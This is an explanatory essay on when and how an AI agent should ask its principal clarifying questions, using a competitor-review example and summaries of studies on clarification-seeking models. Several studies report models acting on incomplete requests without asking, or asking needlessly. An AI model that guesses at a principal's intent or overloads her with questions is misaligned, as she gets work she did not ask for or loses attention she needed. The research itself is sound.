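Even an agent with unlimited hours has to hand its work to someone. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

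As a result, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. The data also come from a single company that is unusually keen on AI. In *Ignore the Writing*, an opinion piece with no measurements, Kostakos (2026) sees the same problem in academic publishing, where one author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a whole reviewing cycle.

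The competitor review could run into this limit too. Suppose the agent had 160 hours and wrote 15 pages on each of the twenty competitors. The manager would have 300 pages to read in the morning. If she has an hour and can read 30 pages in it, she can cover a page and a half on each competitor or six pages on each of five. More computing power would not give her more time to read, so the choice between breadth and depth would remain.

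The agent should therefore include her reading time in its calculation from the start. The scores in the payoff table assume that she reads everything, so a wide review won't score 90 if she never reaches the last twelve entries. Deep research doesn't have to produce a long report, however. Eight hours of work on a competitor can end in one page of conclusions, with the evidence in an optional appendix. She can then cover more in her hour, but she will check less of the work behind each conclusion, much like the reviewers who approved code without comment.

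## Deciding whether to ask, when, and in what form

A question to the manager uses the same scarce attention as a long report. The agent has already asked her once, and she answered "both". It should ask again only if her reply would improve the review enough to justify the interruption, and decision theory has a standard way of estimating that.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns an answer before acting. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models. The agent scores each question by working out how much better it would do on average with the answer than without asking, then subtracting the burden on the user. It asks the question with the highest score, and stops when no question scores above zero.

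The scores for the competitor review are in the payoff table. Suppose the agent thinks breadth and depth are equally likely to be what matters to the manager.

| Split | Score if breadth matters | Score if depth matters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Narrow | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| Mixed | 70 | 65 | 67.5 |

Without an answer, the agent's best choice is Mixed, which scores 67.5 on average. If it knew the answer, it would pick Wide or Narrow to match and score 90 either way. A fully reliable answer is therefore worth 90 − 67.5 = 22.5 points.

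The manager may not give one. If she doesn't reply, or says "both" again, the agent is back where it started and uses Mixed. So the value has to be multiplied by the chance of a usable reply, p, before subtracting the cost of interrupting her, c:

net value of asking = p × 22.5 − c

Let c be 5, meaning that the agent would accept a review 5 points worse to avoid bothering her. If p is 0.8, asking gains 18 − 5 = 13 points. If p is 0.2, it loses 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 points. Asking breaks even when p is 5 ÷ 22.5, or about 0.22. Once she has answered "both", the agent should probably set p for the same question below 0.22. A better question may have a much higher p, so the agent has to decide what it would ask before it decides whether to ask.

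The value of asking also depends on the even odds. If the manager's last three requests were all for price lists, the agent might be 90% sure that she wants breadth. Wide would then score 84 on average, and knowing for certain what she wants would add only 6 points.

She might also give a clear answer that is wrong. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) allows for this by giving each type of question a fixed chance of a mistaken yes and a mistaken no. In the competitor review, if the agent again starts from even odds, the value of her reply falls quickly as mistakes become more likely.

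| Chance that her reply is right | Best split if she says "breadth" | Best split if she says "depth" | Value of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Wide (90) | Narrow (90) | 22.5 |
| 90% | Wide (84) | Narrow (83) | 16 |
| 70% | Wide (72) | Narrow (69) | 3 |
| 60% | Mixed (68) | Mixed (67) | 0 |

A reply from the principal that is right 70% of the time isn't useful enough to justify interrupting her. At 60%, it has no value because the agent would choose Mixed whatever she said.

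All of this depends on probabilities that the agent has to estimate itself. Dong and colleagues have the language model list what the user might want, with a probability for each, and then simulate the user's replies. In a test that combined guessing animals with diagnosing illnesses, this method scored 5.01 points when the penalty per question was 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best of the simpler rules they had tuned. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 an agent would get by never asking, because it kept asking questions that gained less than the penalty. An agent that overestimates its chance of getting a usable reply from the manager would also ask too often.

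### Asking now or after some work

If the agent asks before starting, it can still divide its effort between breadth and depth in any way. If it waits, it can show the principal a draft, which may make a usable reply more likely.

Suppose the agent first spends one hour on each of the twenty competitors, which leaves 20 hours. Another hour on each would complete the Wide split, and four more hours on each of five would complete the Mixed one. The Narrow split would take another 35 hours, so it is no longer possible. If she now says that breadth matters, the agent finishes Wide and scores 90. If she says depth matters, the agent finishes Mixed and scores 65. The average is 77.5, compared with 67.5 without an answer, so a certain answer is now worth only 10 points.

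| When the agent asks | Value of a certain answer | Chance of a usable reply | Net value at a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with no draft | 22.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| After one hour on each competitor, with a draft | 10 | 0.8 | 3 |

On these figures the agent should wait, but that result depends on the assumed rise from 0.2 to 0.8. If the draft raised the chance only to 0.4, the late question would lose a point. If the early question had a chance of about 0.36 or better, asking at the start would do at least as well as waiting. There is also some evidence that the late question, at 50% of the way through the work, comes too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that in one set of tasks, telling an agent its goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through.

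The agent can get a draft sooner by starting with the trial review of one competitor, which leaves 32 hours. That is enough for four more thorough reviews, which would complete the Narrow split, or for about 1.7 hours on each of the other nineteen competitors, close to the Wide split. The manager's answer therefore keeps most of its value. However, a single copy of the agent would need eight hours for the trial, and the manager would be in bed by then, so several copies would have to share the work.

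### How elicitation methods choose a question

Preference elicitation is the study of how to find out what someone wants, usually with as few questions as possible. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, designed a program to advise pregnant women on prenatal tests. Their model had 108 possible outcomes, far too many to ask each woman about in turn. The program works as follows:

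1. It starts with a range of likely preferences, based on those of 51 women from an earlier study.
2. It finds the plan that is best on average across that range.
3. It estimates how much the woman would lose, on average, if it recommended that plan now. If the loss is small enough, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information, uses the answer to narrow the range, and goes back to step 2.

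With a loose stopping rule, the program needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. A stricter rule raised this to between 5.9 and 9. These figures come from recorded preferences, so they don't show how well women would cope with the questions in a clinic. But the program's questions were usually far from the point where a woman would find the two options equally good, which should help because people make most of their mistakes close to that point. For the same reason, the agent should ask the manager to choose between twenty short profiles and five full reviews, rather than between five full reviews and six.

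A system that evaluates questions one at a time can miss the value of asking several, as Boutilier shows with an invented case. The system can pick a safe option that the user rates at about 0.75 out of 1, or one of six gambles. One gamble is worth about 0.95 to her, but the system has not identified which. No single answer would narrow the gambles down enough to beat the safe option, so a system that looks only one question ahead assigns no value to any question, asks nothing and picks the safe option. A system that plans several questions ahead can find the 0.95 gamble.

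The Mixed split is a safe option of this kind. Learning that the manager prefers depth may not help much until the agent also knows which five competitors she means, so each question could look worthless on its own even if asking both would be valuable. But a busy manager may not answer a whole series of questions. If each question has an independent 0.8 chance of getting a usable reply, the agent will get three usable replies in a row only about half the time. It does better to include the five names in the first question.

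An agent that distrusts its own probabilities can instead choose questions that reduce its largest possible regret, the gap between what its choice delivers and what the best choice would have delivered. Wang and Boutilier take this approach in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*.

These older methods need a list of possible outcomes or questions, but a language model can write its own. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues have the model write several different solutions to an unclear request and several questions about it. The model then works out which answer to each question would fit each solution, and asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly. If there are 16 equally likely solutions, a yes-or-no question that divides them eight and eight provides one bit of information, which is the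 maximum. A question that separates one solution from the other 15 provides only about a third of a bit on average.

Questions with more possible answers can provide more information but take more effort to read, so Kobalczyk and colleagues favour questions with few answers. In a guessing game and in programming tasks, their method for choosing questions did better than asking the model directly for a good question. The advantage was smaller with the more capable models they tested. All the tested models are now old, so a current model may gain less from the method.

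A question that divides the agent's drafts evenly isn't necessarily valuable. Asking whether the manager prefers tables or prose might divide them in half without changing how the agent should spend its time. The agent should therefore draft the splits between breadth and depth that it is seriously considering, and look for a question whose answer would change its choice among them. Kobalczyk and colleagues also leave out replies such as "I don't know", which they treat as random noise. "Both" is a similar reply, and it is the one this manager is most likely to give.

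*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask better questions. According to the paper, models tend to ask safe, generic questions unless training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. The reward is how much the user's answer raises the probability the model gives to the user's true goal. During training, a simulated user reveals details only in response to specific questions, because revealing them more freely would reward vague questions too. The manager may have no such goal, so this training can teach an agent to ask specific questions, but probably not how to help her make up her mind.

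### Why a choice of deliverables beats "which matters more?"

If the agent asks the manager "Which matters more, breadth or depth?", it will learn only how she ranks them, when it needs to know how much of one she would give up for the other. She might sincerely answer "breadth" and still prefer the Mixed split to the Wide one, because Mixed gives up some breadth for a larger gain in depth. An agent that relied on that answer would choose the wrong split.

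*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) found that when people ranked the features of news articles by importance, their rankings predicted their choices poorly. The paper tested OPEN, a system that describes articles by ten features, such as whether they discuss science. OPEN works out which comparison between two options would reveal most about the reader, and a language model turns that comparison into a plain question with an example article for each option. About 40 people used each version of the system for five minutes and then chose between real articles in 15 pairs. The weights OPEN learned from the comparisons, which record how much each feature matters as well as the order, predicted these choices better than people's own rankings did. People also did significantly worse when they had to interpret the lists of features themselves,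 without the model's wording and examples.

People can also be wrong about their own rules. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted a ".edu" address when shown one. The manager may likewise say she wants depth until she sees a review with fifteen competitors missing.

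Most of this evidence concerns small personal preferences, and choosing an article is much easier than commissioning a market review. Not all of it favours fixed choices, either. When Handa and colleagues had a language model predict people's choices from the conversation, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons. An open question can bring up something the agent hadn't considered, for example that the manager only cares about the three competitors that sell to hospitals. The agent can get some of that benefit by offering two deliverables and letting her reply in her own words.

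The strongest reason to offer the principal a choice between deliverables is that the agent's calculation is most sensitive to the chance that her reply is right. If a concrete choice raises that chance from 70% to 90%, the value of her reply rises from 3 points to 16. These percentages are illustrative, but the 13-point gain is larger than the entire loss from interrupting her.

### Four ways to word the question

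*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) uses five standards to judge how readable an agent's question is. The user should be able to see what the agent needs and why. The question should ask for one thing, use no jargon, make any requested action concrete, and be as short as clarity allows. Here are four versions of the manager's question, from worst to best.

> "Given the token budget, how should I handle the tradeoff between coverage and analytical depth across parallel instances, and do you have any views on format?"

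This combines two questions in language she may not understand and leaves her to design the split herself. The jargon may lead her to hand the choice to someone else, as in Steffel and Williams's experiment.

> "Which matters more to you, breadth or depth?"

The principal can read the question "breadth or depth?" in a few seconds. But she has already answered it with "both", and even if she chose one, the agent would have to guess how much of the other she would give up.

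> "Would you rather have short profiles of all twenty competitors tomorrow, or full reviews of five and nothing on the other fifteen?"

Now she can picture both documents and see what each would leave out. She still doesn't know which five the agent has in mind, when it needs her reply, or what it will do if she has already gone home.

> "I have time for one of these by tomorrow morning: (A) short profiles of all twenty competitors, or (B) full reviews of the five that took the most customers from us last year, and nothing on the other fifteen. Could you reply A or B by 7 pm? If I don't hear from you, I'll look briefly at all twenty and spend the rest of the time on those five."

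The last version is the longest, but she can answer it with one letter. It also corrects a mistaken list of five before the agent has spent any time on it. The agent will use the Mixed split if she doesn't reply, so she sees a third option that requires nothing from her. That may suit a manager who would rather not be responsible for the choice. If she stays silent, the agent is no worse off than if it hadn't asked, apart from the interruption. Whether her silence also counts as permission depends on how much authority the agent already has.

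The deadline for the principal's reply should fall before the agent's work rules out either breadth or depth. The agent should also name the split it will use if no reply comes. Many people go along with whatever happens automatically, so this should be the split the agent thinks is best given what it knows, even if another would be less work.

### When people stop reading the questions

Most people have accepted a cookie notice without reading it, because the notices appear constantly, accepting is the quickest way to dismiss them, and nothing bad seems to follow. An agent that asks for approval at every step can teach its principal the same habit. Each time the principal approves a request and all goes well, she has less reason to read the next one. When the agent asks how to split the work between breadth and depth, she may not read that question carefully either, because it looks like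 the twenty requests before it.

Approval of a message she hasn't read is worse than no reply. Suppose the agent writes "I'll divide the time evenly among all twenty. OK?" and she clicks "OK" out of habit. The agent takes this as evidence that she wants breadth and chooses Wide. Because she clicked without reading, the odds are still even, and Wide scores 60 on average. If she had ignored the message, the agent would have used Mixed and scored 67.5. Her approval lowers the score by 7.5 points, in addition to interrupting her. If the agent had proposed Narrow, the reduction would have been 12.5 points. She may also believe afterwards that she never agreed to the split, while the agent has a record showing that she did.

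Zhang and colleagues studied what makes an agent's questions tiring, though not whether people start approving without reading. They give each question one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A question is worth asking if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. The points for whether questions were worth asking predicted their judgments almost as well on their own, at 74%, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance, at 57%. The annotators were reading other people's simulated conversations, so the result is only suggestive, but it implies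 that the agent should worry a good deal about asking things it could have found out for itself, and not much about the length of the fourth version above.

Asking the manager again which matters more fails at least one of those tests, because her answer is already in the conversation. It may fail a second, because she may be unable to give a better answer. Asking her to confirm the list of competitors also fails, since she attached it.

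A fixed limit on questions seems to reduce the burden on users more than an instruction to ask sparingly. In Zhang and colleagues' customer-service tests, the instruction reduced that burden by only 16%, while limits of one to three questions reduced it by 36% to 73%, though the agents did the task somewhat less well. For one night's work, the agent could reasonably allow itself one question and save it for asking how to split its effort between breadth and depth.

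It also helps to ask the manager to choose between A and B, because she has to read at least a little to do that, whereas she can click "OK" without reading anything. If she replies "OK" anyway, she probably didn't read the question, and the agent should treat her reply as no answer.

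## How well current agents ask

A well-worded question helps only if the agent recognizes that it needs to ask, asks it, and uses the reply well. Experiments since 2025 have measured these abilities, mostly on tasks with missing facts and simulated users. Recent models usually do a task well once they have all the information, but they are much worse at finding out what they lack.

### Noticing a gap and asking about it

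Models often recognise an ambiguous question and answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions themselves, the models nearly always answered, and even those that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

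The 60–80% figure overstates the models' ability, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. The models were also old ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they explained why a question was ambiguous, they mentioned scope far less often than people did. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope, since the answer could be a continent or a single battle. The choice between breadth and depth, such as how much of a market to cover, is also a matter of scope, so an agent may overlook that ambiguity more easily than a missing name.

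Coding agents show the same reluctance. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real bug reports from a standard test set, SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model shorten each one by removing details such as error messages. Each agent received either the full or the shortened report, along with permission to ask questions. A good agent would ask only about the shortened reports. The wording of the permission ranged from a neutral note that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to a statement that asking was critical to success.

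| Model | Failed to ask when it should: neutral / strong wording | Asked needlessly: neutral / strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

The strong wording made Claude Sonnet 4 better on both counts. It made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek about almost nothing, while Qwen never asked. An instruction to ask more therefore doesn't work reliably across models, and whoever runs the agent would have to test it on the model they use.

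A newer model does better but still acts too readily. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models on 223 pairs of requests from BFCL, a well-known test of tool use. The requests in each pair are the same except that one lacks a piece of information, so the agent should act on the complete request and hold back on the incomplete one. The best model, gpt-5.4, acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for an average of 80.7%. A model that always acted would average 50%.

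The official BFCL score ranks the same model sixth on those items. The scoring program skips the turn where a model should ask, so asking doesn't raise a model's score, and guessing isn't penalized on that turn. Developers who use that score to train or choose models have little reason to improve how the models ask.

Agents may struggle with this partly because they lump different doubts together. An agent can be unsure which of several similar products to put in a basket, or unsure what the shopper wants, and only the second doubt calls for a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested five models on tasks, half of which lacked information. The models reported the two doubts separately and asked whenever doubt about the request passed a threshold. On simulated household tasks, their average score for asking at the right times was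 73% higher than when they reported a single confidence figure. The agent reviewing competitors might be quite sure how to research a company but very unsure how many to cover, and a single figure would hide that difference.

### What Claude Code stops to ask

People use agents differently from researchers, and the best public data on this come from one company, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Cosmic, a software company, puts the figures for the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns for clarification requests and 7.1% for user interruptions.

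Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%), and get approval (11%). Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and only 5% of the time to change what they had asked for.

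Anthropic warns against reading too much into this. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and features such as Plan Mode, which has Claude propose a plan before it starts, may affect the figures. Claude also did the classifying, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the conversations. The data cover one company's agent, used overwhelmingly for software, in late 2025 and early 2026.

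A question that offers a choice is the kind most likely to help the manager, so the 35% is encouraging. But a choice between approaches is usually about how to do something. In later research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. Deciding how many competitors a review covers is closer to deciding what to build. The figures also count only stops, so they don't show how often the user picked one of the options.

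### How much an answer helps

An agent that asks still has to use the reply. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask about the shortened bug reports and had a simulated user answer from the full ones. Every model fixed more bugs than it did without asking. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of the success rates they had with full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 61% of its full-report rate, so the stronger coding model did not make proportionally better use of the answers.

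Asking more questions didn't guarantee success either. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they fixed similar shares of the bugs, 46% and 42%. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen sometimes asked which file to change, then searched for the file even after getting the answer. It fixed 40% of the bugs where it had been told a location and 48% of the others.

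Dividing the work between agents can help. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had separate agents detect missing information and write code. Their team of agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.40% of a set of underspecified coding tasks, while a single agent solved 61.20%. The team asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method still misses many necessary questions because it lets the model decide whether to ask. *CONTRA* instead has the model generate a wide range of questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it identified the necessary ones more accurately than Edwards and Schuster's method on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

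On longer tasks, results depend heavily on the kind of work. Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that models could normally do, creating 285 incomplete versions. The table shows how often a model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first without and then with the option of asking a simulated user.

| Model | Tool-use tasks: runs with a question | Tool-use tasks: solved without → with asking | Code-repair tasks: runs with a question | Code-repair tasks: solved without → with asking |
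|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 on the tool-use tasks while asking fewer questions. On code repair it hardly asked and gained nothing, although GPT-5.2's results show that asking could help. Whether an agent asks on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to whether it will ask on another.

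Pu and colleagues also tested how an agent behaves when it believes its user is busy. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was sitting beside it waiting for questions, or that the user was an executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 runs, the model asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. The benefit of asking, measured in partial credit, fell from 25.6 points with the supervisor to 16.7 with the executive. Each question to the executive helped more on average, so the model mostly dropped less useful questions, but it dropped some useful ones too. An agent working for a busy manager could do the same. An instruction to interrupt only for factual failures would probably rule out asking whether to favor breadth or depth, because neither choice is factually wrong.

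The agents often asked questions poorly. A language model that reviewed the conversations flagged problems with the quality of the questions in 97% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked any, and in 45% of those where Gemini 3 Flash did. The most common problem across models was combining several questions into one.

### When the answer arrives

Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of an answer changes with when the agent receives it. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks made by Pu and colleagues, prevented the agents from asking questions, and inserted the missing information at a set point in each run, as if the user had just remembered it. They defined this point as a percentage of the number of actions the agent normally took with complete instructions. They tested four models in more than 6,000 runs.

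The missing information was of four kinds: goals (what to produce), inputs (which file or data source to use), constraints (limits or thresholds), and context (background knowledge, such as which group "the team" refers to). The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks | Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
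| Tool use | Goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use | Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Tool use | Constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Tool use | Context | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Code repair | Goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair | Input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code repair | Constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Code repair | Context | 75% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 67% |

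Early answers helped most. The value of an answer about the goal fell steeply early on only in the tool-use tasks. Answers about constraints made no difference in those tasks, because agents failed most of them even with full instructions. The context rows are based on very few cases. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated office, agents succeeded so rarely that the effect of timing was barely visible.

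The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. The table supports this only in places. The clearest support comes from tool-use tasks, where success fell from 33% to 25% when an input was supplied 90% of the way through, a difference of about two cases out of 28. A goal supplied equally late made no difference on those tasks. On code repair, every kind of answer was still better than none at 90%. So a late answer is often worthless, but there is little evidence that it usually does harm.

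A choice between breadth and depth is most like a missing goal, which for Pu and colleagues includes unclear scope, and that is a reason to ask the manager early. However, the tool-use tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" there means after the first or second action, and one wrong step could spoil much of the run. Early work is less likely to be wasted in the competitor review, because an hour spent on each company is useful whichever aim she prefers.

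When Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether and when to ask questions in 300 sessions of office tasks, none asked early. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### When people leave out what the agent needs

Simulated users are usually more forthcoming than a manager who replies "both". *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated user with real people on Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks.

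In each task, an agent has to produce a plan, such as a delivery schedule or a staff rota, from a short request and a set of records. An "operator" knows several facts that the records lack and answers questions about a specific thing, such as one vehicle, but not general ones like "any other constraints?". The agent can receive up to 15 messages and should ask before it plans, because only its first plan counts. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it twice.

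Because the tasks are mathematical, a computer program can score every plan. The loss of a plan is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, for a plan that should keep costs low, it is

loss = (cost of the plan − lowest possible cost) / lowest possible cost

with a maximum of 1. The same program works out how much each hidden fact matters:

value of a fact = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

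This is the loss the agent still risks under the safest plan when it doesn't know the fact. It is zero when the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be.

Tang and colleagues tested whether agents would seek the facts that matter by including many pairs of facts that sound equally important, only one of which changes the best plan. In one task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door. Vehicle 1 has to be back at the depot by 10:00, earlier than the records show, and this changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which does not affect the plan.

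The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's return time is worth 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records and 0.007 to one that knows all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride is worth nothing to the first agent and 0.141 to the second. As in Boutilier's gambles example, an agent that judges each question separately would never ask about the ride limit.

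Four recent models tried all 43 tasks with a simulated operator that the researchers had adjusted to reply more like a person.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when given every fact | Average loss of final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
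| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it was given every fact, but when it wasn't, more than half of its first plans were unusable. Before its first plan, it learned 52% of the facts that mattered and 41% of the facts that only seemed relevant. On most of the larger tasks, it asked plenty of questions (about 11 per task) but could not tell which were worth asking, and it learned a slightly larger share of the facts that only seemed relevant (39%) than of those that mattered (37%).

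Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks and sent 321 replies to an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their replies were about 24 characters long, compared with 35 for an ordinary simulated user. The largest difference was in replies to a wrong plan. People rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it in 43% of these replies, compared with 7% for the simulated user.

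This is the closest evidence there is on principals who don't answer usefully, because real people's replies often lacked what the agent needed and the agent had to go on regardless. It suggests that agents developed with ordinary simulated users will expect too much from a reply. An agent that relied on the simulated user's rate would assume a 93% chance of a usable answer when the rate for people was 57%. In the earlier calculation for the competitor review, it would value a question at 0.93 × 22.5 − 5 = 15.9 points, about twice the correct 7.8. These numbers are only illustrative because the rates come from a different situation, and a manager who has already said "both" is surely less likely to give a usable answer.

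The operators' silence did less damage than one might expect. The agent's final plan was unusable in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% with the simulated user. The agent could still infer from a bare rejection that something was wrong, and it had two more attempts. The manager's agent could benefit in the same way by showing her a draft. If she looks at twenty short profiles and replies only "this isn't enough", the agent has learned more about the split than it did from "both".

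These operators, however, held back facts, whereas the manager has declined to choose. Each operator had the correcting fact in written notes and could have passed it on, and each task had a best plan for the agent to find. The operators were also volunteers playing a role, and software told them whether a plan was right.

### Training agents to ask

Prompting is more reliable at changing how often a model asks than at getting it to ask at the right time. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to decide when and how to ask for clarification. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer.

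One reward covers when to ask. The model gains 0.3 if it asks at least once about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear request, and scores 0 if it answers one without asking.

The other reward covers how to ask. After each reply from a simulated user, a separate copy of the model, which stays fixed during training, estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without that reply:

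gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. The gain is about zero for a vague question that draws out nothing new.

The researchers tested the result on 1,952 questions about financial tables, some of which left out a detail such as the year.

| Method | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score (0 to 1) |
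|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompt lets the model decide | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

When the model decided for itself whether to ask, it asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. Training on examples improved its answers, but the trained model never asked. With CIGAsk, it asked about most of the ambiguous questions, but it still asked needlessly about a quarter of the clear ones. Removing the first reward made it ask about far fewer ambiguous questions, and removing the second worsened the answers it gave after asking, so the two rewards seem to have separate effects.

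Like the method of Deng and colleagues, CIGAsk relies on a right answer, and there is none when a principal won't choose between breadth and depth. A question that helped the manager think would therefore earn no more credit than one that annoyed her.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes a little closer to the manager's situation. It uses a simulated user who states no preference when the description of what they want doesn't cover a point. In a check of two trained assistants, 15% and 17% of the user's answers stated no preference. Unlike the manager, who cares about both aims, this user really doesn't mind.

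## When an agent may settle the tradeoff itself

An agent can ask its principal good questions and still have no ranking of breadth and depth when the work has to start. The manager's agent must then know whether it may divide the 40 hours itself or needs her approval first. Whether it has permission doesn't depend on how good its split is.

### What "both", "you decide" and silence permit

"You decide" is the clearest of the three. It lets the agent make only the choice it asked about. If the question was how to divide 40 hours, the agent still can't use 50. The reply also gives the agent less authority than it seems to if the manager didn't understand the question, which is another reason to spell out what each split would leave out.

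The manager in effect let the agent divide the hours when she answered "both", though she didn't say so explicitly. She had read that 40 hours were not enough for twenty thorough reviews, yet she kept the deadline and didn't cancel the work. The agent can't start without dividing the hours somehow. The permission is weaker if she believes the agent can manage both, because then she hasn't accepted that anything will be missing. A short warning before the work starts removes most of that doubt.

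Her answer also narrows the choice. She asked twice for all twenty competitors, so a split that leaves out fifteen is hard to defend as what she ordered. The Wide split is also hard to defend, because it studies none of them in depth. "Both" best supports the Mixed split, which provides some breadth and some depth.

A principal's silence gives an agent no permission it didn't already have. In the English contract case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), an uncle offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard no more. The nephew never replied, and an auctioneer sold the horse to somebody else by mistake. The uncle lost his claim because his nephew's silence did not count as acceptance.

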